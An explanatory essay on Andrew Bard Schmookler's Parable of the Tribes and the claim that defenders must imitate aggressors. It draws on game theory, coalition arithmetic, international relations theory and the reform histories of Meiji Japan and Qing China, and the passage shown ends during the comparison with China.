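# The Parable of the Tribes: when defenders must copy aggressors, from early states to AI races

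## The parable and the ideas behind it

The parable of the tribes is a thought experiment about what happens to peaceful societies when a neighbour turns to conquest. It comes from Andrew Bard Schmookler's *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), a book about why civilisation developed as it did. Schmookler concludes that a single aggressor can force every society within reach to change its way of life, including those that defend themselves successfully.

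In the parable, several tribes live close enough to reach one another. If they all choose peace, they all get it. But if all except one choose peace, the remaining tribe can attack the others for land and subjects. It kills the people of one neighbouring tribe and takes their territory. It defeats another but lets the people live, and reorganises them to serve their conquerors. A third tribe sees what is coming and flees to a remote place nobody else wants, and the aggressor takes the land it left. A fourth stays and fights. To have any hope of winning, it needs whatever makes the aggressor strong, such as a better metal or a chief whom everyone obeys, so it becomes more like the aggressor.

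Schmookler calls these outcomes destruction, absorption and transformation, withdrawal, and imitation, and he argues that the ways of power spread in all four. The harm is obvious when a tribe is destroyed, conquered or driven out. Imitation is the troubling outcome because the defender wins and keeps its independence, but loses some of what made it different from the tribe it was resisting. How much it loses depends on whether it copies the rival's organisation, technology or aims. Copying a spearhead, for example, changes a tribe much less than adopting the aim of conquest.

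Schmookler, an American born in 1946, has spent most of his career outside university departments. He took his first degree at Harvard and his doctorate at Berkeley and the Graduate Theological Union, in a programme created specially to accommodate his theory, according to The Wisdom Page's *Andrew Bard Schmookler*. He says the core idea came to him in 1970 and took written form more than a decade later. By the time the University of California Press published the book, he was working on nuclear defence issues at a research foundation, and the book mentions the American-Soviet arms race repeatedly. The first edition won the 1984 Erik Erikson Prize, according to SUNY Press' *Andrew Bard Schmookler*. A second edition followed in 1995, with a new afterword on world order that covers the Gulf crisis and Yugoslavia. Schmookler lists Walter Bagehot, William McNeill and Robert Carneiro among the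 writers who had already stated parts of his idea, and claims only to have been the first to develop it and use it as a key to history as a whole.

### Why civilisation has not served people better

Schmookler began with a puzzle about progress. He thinks most people hold an unstated theory of how societies change, which he calls the commonsense view. In this view, people look for ways to live better, try things, keep what works and borrow what their neighbours do well. He illustrates this with cooking. Over the generations, people learn which plants are poisonous and which taste good, regions trade ingredients and recipes, and the food improves. If everything else in a culture developed this way, each generation would start with more options and experience than the last, and ten thousand years of it should have produced something splendid.

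For most of that time, civilisation produced slavery, rigid social ranks and bloodier wars. Schmookler compares it, as a device for meeting human needs, to a Rube Goldberg cartoon in which a machine the size of a house lights a cigarette. He grants that some of the damage came from bad choices or from results people could not foresee, as when irrigation turns a desert green but generations later leaves the soil full of salt. But he finds that earlier people mostly responded to their situations sensibly and resourcefully, and he concludes that something other than their choices must have shaped the course of events.

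A reader who thinks civilisation has served people rather well will see less need for Schmookler's explanation. Schmookler replies that the comfortable centuries are few and recent, and that the comfort may be incidental. Such comfort could end when it stops being useful, as a dairy cow's does when she becomes worth more as meat.

### Power, anarchy and selection

His explanation relies on three terms. The first is power, which he defines as "the capacity to achieve one's will against the will of another". Power in this sense is a relation between actors, so a good harvest is not power, although the soldiers it feeds may be. Power starts to matter when two societies want something they cannot both have.

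Anarchy means that no authority above the competing groups can restrain them. An empire with strict internal order still lives in anarchy if nobody has authority over both it and its neighbours. Schmookler traces this condition to farming. Bands of hunters and gatherers could grow only as far as the wild food allowed, but farming societies could keep growing, and in a finite world they ran into one another. Each then had to either stop and accept scarcity or keep expanding through aggression. With many societies and nobody to restrain them, some were sure to choose aggression. The freedom each society experienced produced a system in which none of them could end the struggle.

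Schmookler takes the idea of selection from Darwin. It needs a variety of forms and a process that sorts them by a consistent standard. Farming created the variety by letting societies organise themselves in ways that foraging bands never could. The struggle among these societies then sorted them by whether they had enough power to survive. Selection for power is the process by which ways of life that add to competitive power survive and spread, whether or not people want them. People with iron displace people with copper, riders displace people on foot, and societies under firm central leadership displace looser ones. The process has no natural end, because someone can always invent something stronger. Schmookler remarks that Rome's power would not be enough to survive on today, even in the weaker parts of the world.

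Selection acts on culture as well as on whole societies. In *Better Human Story # 5*, an essay that restates the theory, Schmookler (2017) writes that competition makes certain cultural possibilities prevail over others. A people can therefore keep its name, language and territory while selection removes much of the rest of its culture.

His best-known illustration is a moth. When coal dust coated Britain, birds could easily spot pale moths against the dirty background, and the species darkened over generations. Its colour changed without becoming the purpose of the moths' lives or affecting how they flew or what they ate. Similarly, Schmookler argues, selection for power could have steered the development of civilisation even though most people were usually busy with other things. He has had trouble getting across that his argument requires only that societies without enough power tend to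 disappear. On OpEdNews he recalls a Harvard psychiatrist who admired the book but kept trying to turn it into a theory about motives, as if it required everyone to crave power.

The real peppered moth supports and extends the analogy. *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* reports that geneticists trace the moth's dark form to a single mutation. This form became common in the nineteenth century because birds ate more of the pale moths, not because individual moths changed colour. *Avian vision models and field experiments* describes how the biologist Bernard Kettlewell found strong selection against pale moths in sooty woods and against dark moths in clean ones. Dark moths could still make up as much as 80 per cent of a population in unpolluted country where their colour was a handicap, which fits Schmookler's remark that weaker ways of life may last for centuries beside stronger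 ones. Once the Clean Air Acts of the 1950s had reduced the soot, the pale form recovered. The direction of selection depended on surroundings that could change, and Schmookler's hope that people might one day end the anarchy among societies rests on much the same idea.

Selection for power is hard to tell apart from ordinary borrowing, because both explanations predict that successful innovations spread and that cultures grow more alike. On the commonsense view, an innovation spreads because people like what it does for them, while on Schmookler's it spreads because those who refuse it lose to those who accept it. Many innovations both please people and give them an advantage over those who refuse. Schmookler concedes that the long rise in the power of societies does not prove that selection for power caused it, since the same changes often helped people towards goals that had nothing to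 do with rivals. He also allows that antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty can spread by choice. He claims that selection for power has been one very important force among several. Evidence for it has to come from cases in which people adopted something they would otherwise have rejected.

### Two dilemmas that resemble the parable

Students of international politics call a similar problem the security dilemma. John Herz named it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), which describes groups that gather power to feel safe, frighten their neighbours by doing so, and then have to prepare for what those neighbours may do. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it more tightly as a situation in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but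 a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended.

The prisoner's dilemma is a related idea, but more exact and more pessimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep quiet than if they both confess. With two tribes in place of the suspects, the game looks like this. In each box, the first number is tribe A's ranking of the outcome and the second is tribe B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

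| | B stays unarmed | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays unarmed** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stays unarmed, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by not arming. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by not arming. So A arms in either case, B reasons the same way, and they end up with 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if neither had armed.

The table assumes that each tribe most wants to be the only one with weapons. Jervis thought that many states would prefer peace all round, and he modelled them with a different game, the stag hunt, in which hunters who work together catch a stag but any of them may run off after a rabbit. In the table, this means swapping the 3s and the 4s. Arming is then A's better choice only if B arms, so A's decision depends on how far it trusts B. If the rankings are treated as amounts and p is the probability that B stays unarmed, staying unarmed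 is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A does better to stay unarmed when p is above one half. But an unarmed tribe that guesses wrong will be wiped out, so the worst outcome should be much worse than 1. If it is −7, A needs to be more than 90 per cent sure of B to stay unarmed, and two tribes that both want peace can still arm if each sees a ten per cent chance that the other will.

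That sensitivity to the worst case is central to Jervis's article. He argues that the harm a state would suffer if exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else, and that states able to survive a mistake can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could safely ignore small upheavals on the Continent because the sea protected it, while Austria, with strong neighbours on every side, could not.

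The parable overlaps with both dilemmas, and Schmookler himself uses a version of them when he compares nations to people in a burning theatre, who must each trample others or burn. But the security dilemma can trap tribes that all want to be left alone, in which case better information or a convincing promise might free them. In the parable, one tribe does intend conquest, so its neighbours are right to be afraid.

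The other difference is in what the theory explains. Someone analysing a prisoner's dilemma takes the players and their preferences as given and works out what a rational player does. Schmookler asks which kinds of society survive many rounds and what they come to want. Over time, he suggests, selection favours peoples who want power beyond any material need. In the table's terms, tribes whose first choice was peace give way to tribes whose first choice is to be the only one armed, so a stag hunt gradually becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Evolutionary versions of game theory, in which players with higher payoffs multiply faster, come closer to his idea, though in the basic form the payoffs stay fixed while the population changes. Schmookler takes the wasted money and the risk of war in an arms race seriously, but because of his focus on selection, he sees the main loss as the ways of living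 that it permanently rules out.

Schmookler acknowledges that people differ from moths. A moth with human intelligence would have looked for a way to darken itself rather than wait for it to happen by accident. Human societies do look for ways to adapt, so selection among them works partly through deliberate decisions by people who have seen what happened to their neighbours. This makes imitation the outcome most worth studying. Foresight speeds up the copying, but it also makes mistakes possible. A government can arm against a rival weapons programme that does not exist, and a company can drop its precautions to keep up with a competitor it has misjudged. Leaders who say that a rival left them no choice may be right, or they may be excusing something they wanted to do anyway. The same two questions apply whether they were reforming a state, building a weapon or training an AI model: did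 the defender have to imitate, and how much did imitation damage what it was defending?

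## Why defence is said to require imitation

The parable is short enough to set out as an argument. In the first two chapters of his book, Schmookler relies on five premises.

1. Farming societies can keep growing, so in a finite world they come to want the same land.
2. No authority above them can settle their disputes or restrain them.
3. They differ in organisation, technology and beliefs, and some of these differences make a society stronger against its neighbours.
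4. At least one of them chooses conquest.
5. Only power can stop power.

He concludes that the ways of power spread whether the aggressor's neighbours perish, submit, flee or copy it.

The premise that someone will choose conquest requires only that people be capable of aggression and that there be enough societies for long enough. Suppose twenty societies live within reach of one another, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of turning to conquest in any generation. The chance that all twenty stay peaceful for one generation is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 67 per cent. Over ten generations it drops below 2 per cent. Two societies with the same tendencies would have a 67 per cent chance of staying peaceful for all ten generations. Schmookler saw some hope in the cold war for this reason. With only two superpowers, he wrote, a much more peaceful world required both to choose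 it, which was more reasonable to hope for than ten out of ten or a hundred out of a hundred.

He spends longer on the evidence that war grew with farming. The sociologist Gerhard Lenski found that fighting was occasional among hunters and gatherers but a way of life among simple gardeners, and the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe reported weapons in the grave of every adult man from the later Neolithic. Other writers thought that foraging bands had always fought hard. His argument holds even if they are right, because selection has few differences to act on when bands all live in much the same way.

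Anarchy is a matter of degree. In *Better Human Story # 5-- The Parable of the Tribes*, Schmookler (2017) tells a reader who thought "no order" an overstatement that he meant the conditions in which civilisation began. He grants that treaties, international law and the United Nations have since created some order. But he sees nothing yet that can restrain the strongest states, citing China in Tibet, Russia in Chechnya and the United States in Iraq.

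The remaining premise, that only power can stop power, is close to true by definition. Anyone who stops an aggressor has power in Schmookler's sense, including a league of small neighbours or a population too stubborn to govern. Schmookler also writes that successful defence "requires a society to become more like the society that threatens it". This is a much stronger claim, and it does not follow from the premise, because the defender's power need not be of the same kind as the aggressor's. Most of the difficulties with the parable start with this claim.

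### How power spreads in each outcome

Destruction is the simplest case. The victims' culture disappears with them, and the victors bring in their own people and methods. Schmookler expects this mostly where the gap in power is wide and the invaders want the land but not its inhabitants, as in Australia and much of North America. But destruction spreads a way of life only if the two sides live differently. In another of his examples, the Athenians took the island of Melos during the Peloponnesian War, killed the grown men, sold the women and children, and sent out five hundred colonists. Because this replaced one Greek community with another, it did little to spread the ways of power.

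Absorption can mean anything from paying tribute to being completely reorganised. The Incas and then the Spanish ruled Peru without changing village life much. In the hills of Ceylon, the British cleared the forest, gave the land to English companies and brought in Tamil labourers from India, within about a century. Schmookler's explanation is that conquerors who live and farm much as their subjects do can simply collect taxes, while conquerors with a far more productive system gain by installing it. Roman rule accordingly went deeper in Gaul and Spain than in the Middle East, where people already had comparable organisation and technology.

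A tribe that withdraws may not change at all. In this case power spreads only because the aggressor gets the land the tribe left. Schmookler adds that escape only delays contact, since better transport and growing populations eventually bring strangers to even the remotest forest. Most farmers cannot flee anyway, because they cannot take their fields and towns with them. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro, whose work Schmookler draws on, pointed out that the earliest large states arose where farmland was scarce and enclosed, as along the Nile and in the valleys of Peru. Societies there could grow only at one another's expense, and the winners annexed the losers.

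Neighbours who watch a rival grow have time to copy what it does, but a people who first learn of a threat when gunboats appear offshore can do little about it. As the first cities of Mesopotamia became stronger and more aggressive, people around them had to gather into similar settlements. In Europe, Poland and Venice failed to strengthen their central governments and disappeared as independent states before the end of the eighteenth century. After Prussia defeated France in 1870, the other continental countries adopted conscription, and by 1888 Europe's peacetime armies held three million men, as many as at the height of the Napoleonic Wars.

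Schmookler later suggests a fifth outcome, which he calls escalation. A society that fears its rivals may invent something stronger than they have, instead of copying them. Its lead lasts only until they catch up, and it is then in a more dangerous contest than before.

### What the argument leaves unstated

The argument needs several premises beyond these to show that defenders must imitate aggressors. One, which Schmookler uses without listing, is that conquest is profitable. He says hunters and gatherers did not build empires partly because they had no stores worth plundering and nobody could profit by enslaving them. Farming changed that. But conquest may stop being profitable for settled societies too if subjects resist hard enough, or if an invader cannot carry off whatever makes a place rich.

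The argument also requires that the defender can copy the aggressor's advantage and has no other answer to it. Neither was true of the settled peoples who faced the Mongols. Schmookler quotes the historian René Grousset on the mounted archer of the steppe, who trained from childhood by hunting deer at a gallop, and whom no Chinese, Iranian, Russian, Pole or Hungarian could equal. Farmers could hardly have matched him without giving up farming. Artillery ended his advantage when Ivan the Terrible used it against the last heirs of the Golden Horde and the Kangxi emperor used it against the Kalmyks. Settled societies were better at making and using such heavy technology. They won by developing a strength that nomads lacked, which made them less like the aggressor in that respect. Schmookler tells the story to show that settled life had the greater potential for power. The story supports that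 claim, but it also counts against his claim that successful defence requires resembling the aggressor.

A defender who has to imitate may still be able to copy selectively. Imitation requires the greatest sacrifice when the advantage depends on a particular way of life. Schmookler cites the economist Simon Kuznets, who held that steam and electric power are incompatible with family enterprises, illiteracy and slavery, and that modern technology is incompatible with large extended families and the veneration of undisturbed nature. Most people would welcome the loss of at least some of these. Elsewhere Schmookler compares the demands of power to a rule that every building must reach a certain height. A stone temple, an office building and a stadium may all satisfy the rule, but the required height keeps rising, and he is unsure how much the remaining differences matter. They might matter little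 to somebody who wanted to live on the ground among the trees.

States can also drop part of a bundle once the danger has passed. Napoleon's enemies recognised that they had to use his methods against him. After they had won, they made France abandon the system that had conquered Europe, and according to the political theorist Bertrand de Jouvenel, only Prussia kept some of it. The others gave up a large part of what they had copied for about half a century, until Prussia's victory frightened them into adopting it again.

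### When the defenders combine

The argument also depends on the defenders facing the aggressor one at a time. Suppose that ten tribes have a strength of 10 each, and that the stronger side always wins. One tribe reorganises itself for war and reaches 15. Each tribe it conquers then adds 5 rather than its original 10, because unwilling subjects serve badly. Any tribe that fights the aggressor alone loses, but the other nine have a combined strength of 90. After *k* conquests, the aggressor has 15 + 5*k* and the tribes that remain free have 10(9 − *k*) between them.

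| Conquests so far | Aggressor | Free tribes together | Fewest free tribes that can beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 90 | 2 of 9 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 3 of 8 |
| 2 | 25 | 70 | 3 of 7 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 4 of 6 |
| 4 | 35 | 50 | 4 of 5 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | none (a tie) |
| 6 | 45 | 30 | none |

The free tribes together are stronger than the aggressor until the fifth conquest, when the two sides are equal at 40. Before then, they can stop it without reorganising themselves if enough of them fight. Any two are enough at the start, but after four conquests all but one of the remaining free tribes must fight.

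Copying helps less here than the parable suggests. A tribe that reorganises before the first conquest also reaches 15 and can hold the aggressor to a draw. But once the aggressor has conquered one neighbour, it has 20 and beats a lone imitator, so the tribes can give up their old way of life and still fall one after another. If all the survivors both copy and combine, and each conquest still adds 5, the tie comes after six conquests instead of five. In this example, allies help a tribe much more than reorganising does.

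The result also depends on what the aggressor gains from winning. If each conquered tribe adds no strength and ties down 2 units in garrisons, the aggressor has only 9 units left to fight with after three conquests, and any free tribe can beat it without allies.

So aggression forces imitation only if the coalition fails, which it may well do. Fighting brings losses, and a tribe can avoid them and still benefit if its neighbours stop the aggressor. Tribes far from the danger would rather wait, although more of them are then needed. Some may make a separate peace, or join the attack for a share of the land. Allies also tend to fight less well than a single army. If poor coordination halves their effective strength, the aggressor matches them after three conquests. Still, all nine tribes acting together at the start would lose only if they wasted more than five-sixths of their strength.

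Schmookler nearly states the premise that defenders do not unite. He writes that power spread like a disease because civilisation was too poorly integrated to mobilise resistance against small intrusions, and that only in modern times can all the powers assemble to deal with the problem together. This may explain why peoples on different continents did not unite against European empires, but it does not explain why the tribes in the parable, who all live within reach of one another, do not unite.

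Schmookler's remarks about NATO offer a better explanation. Writing in the early 1980s, he thought its loose structure left the West considerably more vulnerable, since nobody could prevent the French from acting independently or the Danes from free-riding. The Soviet army held the Warsaw Pact together by occupation, but he added that resentment might destroy the Soviet empire in the long run. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, less than ten years later, while NATO, a voluntary alliance, survived.

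The afterword to the second edition adds two cases. A coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, but Schmookler believes it would never have mobilised so effectively without the region's oil. When Serbian forces attacked Croatia and then Bosnia, the great powers mostly just made appeals, and he asks why they took two years to find the will to act. These cases suggest that small countries under attack could count on strong outsiders only when those outsiders had something to lose themselves.

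Some coalitions also transform their members. Long confrontation with Rome led peoples on the Rhine and the upper Danube to form the larger federations of the Franks and the Alamanni, which could concentrate many more men against the frontier. Supporters of the American constitution argued in *The Federalist* that the states would defend themselves better as one country. In both cases small societies became safer by giving up some of their independence to a bigger one. Schmookler counts such unions as part of the long growth in the size of societies, and they resemble, on a small scale, the remedy he proposes for the world. Members of an alliance give up far less independence when they keep their own laws and can leave. Coalition therefore belongs alongside his other outcomes, and only the most permanent coalitions come close to imitation.

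### Tolerant conquerors, stubborn cultures and the Mongols

Schmookler thinks the simple form of the parable is too mechanical. One of his qualifications is that conquerors who treat people well meet less resistance and so need less force. Some peoples welcomed Alexander the Great, who was known for mercy towards those who did not oppose him, while Hitler's reliance on coercion provoked resistance all over Europe. Machiavelli thought Florence could have ruled Tuscany if it had treated its neighbours less harshly. Even a ruler who cares only about power therefore has some reason to be tolerant, though this does little for peoples too weak to resist.

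Cultures also last because parents pass them on, often without intending to. Mao tried to root out Chinese tradition but, in Schmookler's view, unintentionally gave his revolution a strongly Confucian character. Jews kept a distinct identity for two thousand years without a homeland, despite repeated persecution. To replace a culture, a conqueror has to interfere for a long time in how people raise their children.

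The Mongol conquests of China are harder to explain with this theory. Nomads with fewer people and a simpler material culture defeated a sophisticated settled state, then adopted Chinese ways instead of imposing their own. Schmookler answers the first difficulty by arguing that the nomads were not backward at war. Chronic fighting on the steppe had selected for discipline and tight command before Genghis Khan attacked China. China was also divided among three states, and he attacked the weakest first.

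He replies to the second that winning a war is different from controlling the peace. When the Mongols took Beijing in 1215, they massacred the inhabitants and burned the city because, in Grousset's account, they knew of nothing else to do with it. They had no system that could get more out of China than the Chinese system did. To draw on the country's wealth, they had to leave that system running and learn to govern through the landed gentry. Schmookler concedes in a note that comfort also played a part, since life was more pleasant at a Chinese court than on the steppe.

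The reply about controlling the peace is good because it follows from the same rule about gaps that explains Ceylon. The British had a more productive system to install, and the Mongols did not. But the reply changes the theory. In the parable the victors' way of life spreads, whereas in China the victors adopted the losers' way of life because it was better at producing wealth. "The ways of power" now has to mean whatever yields the most usable resources in the long run, no matter who wins the battles, so a people can lose a war and still keep most of what it was defending.

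### What could count against the theory

These replies leave Schmookler open to the charge that nothing could refute his theory. He can explain a weak society's fall as selection and its survival as a sign that selection is slow. If the society flees, he can point out that the strong now hold its land, and if its conquerors adopt its customs, he can conclude that those customs were the powerful ones. He himself says that the action of history "looks the same" through his theory, which concerns the long-term direction of events.

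Schmookler's statement that all four outcomes spread power reflects how he chose to count them more than it does a discovery about history, most plainly when he counts withdrawal as a victory for power. If a tribe moves to the hills and lives there in its old way for five hundred years, the aggressor has gained territory, and it is reasonable to say that power has spread over more land. But the tribe has kept what it set out to keep. Schmookler says that power is becoming universal, which is a claim about whether anyone can go on living differently, and the tribe is evidence against it for as long as it lasts. He gives no date by which such refuges must fail, so none of them can ever prove him wrong.

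The word "power" raises a similar problem. If the only sign of a society's power is that it won, the claim that the powerful prevail is circular. Schmookler mostly avoids this in his third chapter, where he attributes a society's strength to a large population, a large territory, specialised occupations and effective central control. A historian can look for these before knowing who won. The Mongols conquered China despite having far fewer people, which counts against a simple version of the theory. Explaining the defeat by Chinese disunity is fair, because historians can check for disunity without inferring it from the defeat.

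Several of his other claims could also turn out false. If he is right, conquest should change people most where the gap in productive power is widest and the occupation longest. Isolated peoples should keep their weaker ways of life until a stronger neighbour arrives, rather than drop them as soon as they hear of an alternative. Competing states should develop powerful technology faster than an empire without equals. Schmookler thinks Europe and China support this last claim. The Chinese court, afraid of bandits as well as invaders, limited the spread of knowledge about firearms, whereas no European ruler could have stopped his rivals from improving theirs.

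Schmookler acknowledges that India fits the last claim badly. For much of the two thousand years after the Mauryan empire, it had many warring kingdoms and no lasting authority above them, yet it neither united as China did nor matched Europe's inventiveness. The historian A. L. Basham described an ethic in which kings fought for glory and homage, and a defeated king might submit and keep his throne. Schmookler suggests that rulers who could bear to lose had less reason to invent. He regards this as a local peculiarity that slowed selection, and notes that India's divisions eventually helped a relatively small number of British to dominate it. The British conquest supports his view of the long run, but the delay was very long and came from shared customs about how to treat the loser, which his premises leave out.

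### Waltz and Wendt on what anarchy does

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, made a related argument about modern states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He held that competition tends to make competitors alike, because states that ignore their rivals' successful practices put themselves at a disadvantage. He too used Prussia as an example. After its victories over Austria and France, the major continental powers and Japan imitated its military staff system. Britain and the United States did not, and Waltz said this was because they were outside the immediate arena of competition.

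Waltz also expected anarchy to produce coalitions. He argued that weaker states, when free to choose, tend to line up against the strongest because it threatens them. On this view, the ten tribes should combine early, and most should survive as independent tribes. He added that states die much less often than companies do. If so, elimination can explain little of any growing likeness among states, and the likeness must come mainly from leaders who decide to copy.

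The historical evidence for Waltz's view is mixed. Qin's rivals in ancient China allied against it more than once, but it had conquered them all by 221 BC. Schmookler cites the sociologist Charles Tilly's estimate that Europe had five hundred formally autonomous governments less than five centuries ago and fewer than fifty by the 1970s. Many states disappeared in some periods and hardly any in others. The claim that defenders must imitate aggressors fits better in periods when defeat meant a state's extinction.

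Alexander Wendt, another political scientist, disputed the idea that anarchy, the absence of a world government, dictates how states behave. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), he argued that self-help, in which every state relies on itself and fears the rest, follows from how states have treated one another and what they have come to expect, and that anarchy alone does not produce it. The United States, for example, views British missiles differently from how it viewed Soviet ones, and Canada and Cuba view American military power differently.

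This weakens the parable less than it weakens Waltz's argument. Schmookler assumes that one tribe has already chosen conquest, so he does not need anarchy alone to make tribes hostile. Wendt considered that case. He agreed that the victims of a predator will always defend themselves, but thought that their past dealings with one another would decide whether they did so together or separately. A predator may drive strangers to rely only on themselves, while groups that have cooperated for generations may resist it together.

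The disagreement therefore depends on whether defenders combine, and Wendt's point about history matters most at the beginning. Tribes that already help one another need only two of the nine to act before any has fallen. If they have never trusted each other, they have to learn to do so while the aggressor grows, and after four conquests they need four of the remaining five to act.

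## Japan after 1853, and how typical it was

Japan is Schmookler's leading modern example of imitation. He argues that after Western warships arrived, it had to industrialise or be absorbed by a stronger power. It faced those powers without allies, like a lone tribe in the parable, and within about forty years it was taking territory from its neighbours. Because the pressure began at a known date, it is easier to compare what Japanese people wanted before the threat with what they did afterwards.

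### From seclusion to empire

The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, had kept Japan largely at peace since the early seventeenth century. They outlawed Christianity, forbade Japanese ships to travel abroad and allowed only Chinese and Dutch ships to trade, through Nagasaki. Yet they directly ruled only about 15 per cent of the country. *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2017) explains that some 260 lords held the rest as domains with their own armies, taxes and laws. Japan had neither a national army nor a national treasury. In *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan*, Smith dismisses as mythology the familiar story that Japan was isolated and despotic until an American opened it. Britain's defeat of China in the First Opium War (1839–42) alarmed Japan's leaders.

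In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed four warships into Edo Bay, now Tokyo Bay, and demanded that Japan open its ports. He said he would return with more ships, and the next year he did. His orders allowed force only as a last resort, in self-defence, because only Congress could declare war. The US government hoped the show of force would be enough, according to History News Network. The shogun's officials could not safely assume that Perry was bluffing. They signed a treaty in 1854 and broader ones from 1858. Under these "unequal treaties", Japan opened more ports, gave up the right to set its own tariffs and let foreigners live under their own countries' laws.

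In 1863 British ships bombarded Kagoshima, the capital of the Satsuma domain, after Satsuma samurai had attacked British subjects. British, French, Dutch and American ships shelled the Choshu domain the following year. In 1868 Satsuma, Choshu and two other domains overthrew the shogun under the slogan "revere the emperor, expel the barbarians". Once in power, their leaders dropped the aim of expelling foreigners and began to westernise the country. Some of them had probably used the slogan mainly as a weapon against the shogun. But many of their followers had fought to keep foreigners out and got westernisation instead, which is the kind of evidence needed to support Schmookler's theory.

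The new Meiji government, named after the emperor's reign, first brought the domains under central control. The lords handed over their registers of land and people in 1869, and two years later the government began to replace the domains with prefectures. In 1873 it introduced conscription, so that the army no longer depended on the samurai, the hereditary warriors. It chose its foreign models deliberately. Haym and Motin (2025) report in *Best Practices and Elite Belief* that Japan followed the French for its army, the British for its navy and the Germans for conscription. The government also built railways, made schooling compulsory and paid for much of its programme with a new land tax.

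Many Japanese hated these changes. Farmers rose against the tax, the schools and the draft, in some places after hearing rumours that the government was drawing people's blood and sending it down the telegraph wires for foreigners to drink. Some risings involved as many as 100,000 people. The government often executed the instigators, but it also cut the land tax from 3 to 2.5 per cent of the land's value and compulsory schooling from eight years to three. Samurai had led the overthrow of the shogun, but within ten years their own government had abolished their class, ending their stipends and their right to carry swords. When the samurai of Satsuma revolted in 1877, an army of conscripts defeated them.

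Japan was soon treating Korea much as the West had treated Japan. In 1873 Japan's leaders argued over whether to invade Korea, and those who preferred to wait won, partly because they feared that Western powers would intervene. Three years later Japan used warships to obtain a treaty that opened Korean ports and exempted Japanese residents from Korean law. It took Taiwan after defeating China in 1894–95, made Korea a protectorate after defeating Russia in 1905, and annexed Korea in 1910.

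### What the reformers wanted anyway

Historians call a programme like this defensive modernisation, meaning that a state reforms itself on a rival's model to avoid conquest. OER Project, a publisher of world history teaching material, applies the term to Meiji Japan but adds that the reforms were not a total imitation. Some of them also addressed complaints much older than Perry's visit. Many samurai were in debt to merchants, whom the official Confucian ranking placed at the bottom of society, and Willamette University's *Summary of Events Prior to the Resoration and Beyond* describes a country "about to explode" before any Americans arrived. In the late eighteenth century the scholar Nakai Chikuzan had urged the shogunate, without success, to adopt uniform policies on schooling and money. In such matters the foreign threat mainly gave reformers an opportunity to pursue existing aims.

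The shogunate had also begun to modernise before it fell. It was building a modern navy, had French instructors training some of its troops, and had approved the first railway, from Edo to Yokohama. Koyama and colleagues find that the two sides in the civil war disagreed about reform much less than their slogans suggest, since both thought Japan had to unite to resist foreigners. If either side would have done much the same after winning, the foreign threat explains the main direction of reform better than the winners' opinions do.

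Japan reformed its laws under a different kind of pressure. Western governments would not place their citizens under Japanese law until Japan's courts and police resembled their own, so Japan rewrote its legal codes. According to Haym and Motin, it also gave its constitution a democratic appearance, partly to impress those governments. Japan was copying its rivals to win their acceptance, but its purpose was still to escape their control.

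The case that Japan had to copy its rivals is weakest for its empire. In 1887 Inoue Kaoru, one of the leading reformers, wanted "a new, European-style empire on the edge of Asia", which suggests that Japan's leaders had copied an aim as well as a method. They also cited security. Yamagata Aritomo, the prime minister, told parliament in 1890 that Japan had to protect a "line of advantage" beyond its borders, meaning Korea. He had some grounds for worry. After Japan beat China in 1895, Russia, France and Germany made it return the Liaodong peninsula, and three years later Russia leased the tip of the peninsula.

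Britain agreed in July 1894 to give up its legal privileges in Japan, days before the war with China began. By then Japan had a modern army and navy and the promise of legal equality, and it had not yet taken Taiwan or Korea. Ruling Korea may have made Japan safer from Russia, but Japan did not need to rule Korea to resist the threat Perry posed.

### China and Siam under the same pressure

Qing China faced similar threats with many more people and a much older central government, yet it reformed less. From the 1860s its Self-Strengthening Movement set up arsenals, shipyards and language schools but left most institutions alone. The authorities tore up China's first working railway in 1877 amid local unrest. The court announced reforms like Japan's only after losing a war to Japan. These reforms included provincial assemblies, which helped overthrow the dynasty in 1911–12.

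Koyama and colleagues attribute the difference to the two countries' sizes and the number of fronts each had to defend. In their model a country is a line, and enemies may attack at either end. The damage from an attack shrinks by 4 for each unit of distance inland. A government chooses where to put its base and how much strength, *M*, to build there. Building that strength costs 10 + 0.1*M*², and it shrinks by 8 for each unit of distance from the base. The government collects 10 in tax from each unit of the line, and it falls if it runs a deficit or leaves a stretch longer than 0.4 unprotected. Japan is 2 units long and China is 18.

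With a serious threat *T* at one end only, the government puts its base near that frontier and needs *M* = *T* − 1.6, however long the country is. With serious threats at both ends, it has to reach both from one base. It then needs the average of the two threats plus 4*L* − 4.8, where *L* is the country's length. For Japan the second part comes to 3.2 and for China to 67.2, and the cost rises with the square of the total. The model then gives these net revenues before any reform:

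| | One government | Two governments, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, no threat | 10 | 0 |
| Japan, threat of 5 at each end | 3.3 | −2.3 |
| China, threat of 20 in the north | 136.1 | 126.1 |
| China, 20 in the north and 5 on the coast | −465.2 | 125.0 |

Threats from both sides push Japan to unite and China to divide. They also affect whether each can reform. Some people lose from reform and resist it, so the state needs at least a little strength everywhere. A united Japan that can defend both ends already has this strength. In a divided China, each government guards its own frontier and barely governs the interior. The northern government would have to spend about 157 more to extend its reach far enough to reform. It would gain 45 from a reform that raised incomes by half and 180 from one that tripled them, so officials who disagreed about the benefits would also disagree about whether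 to reform.

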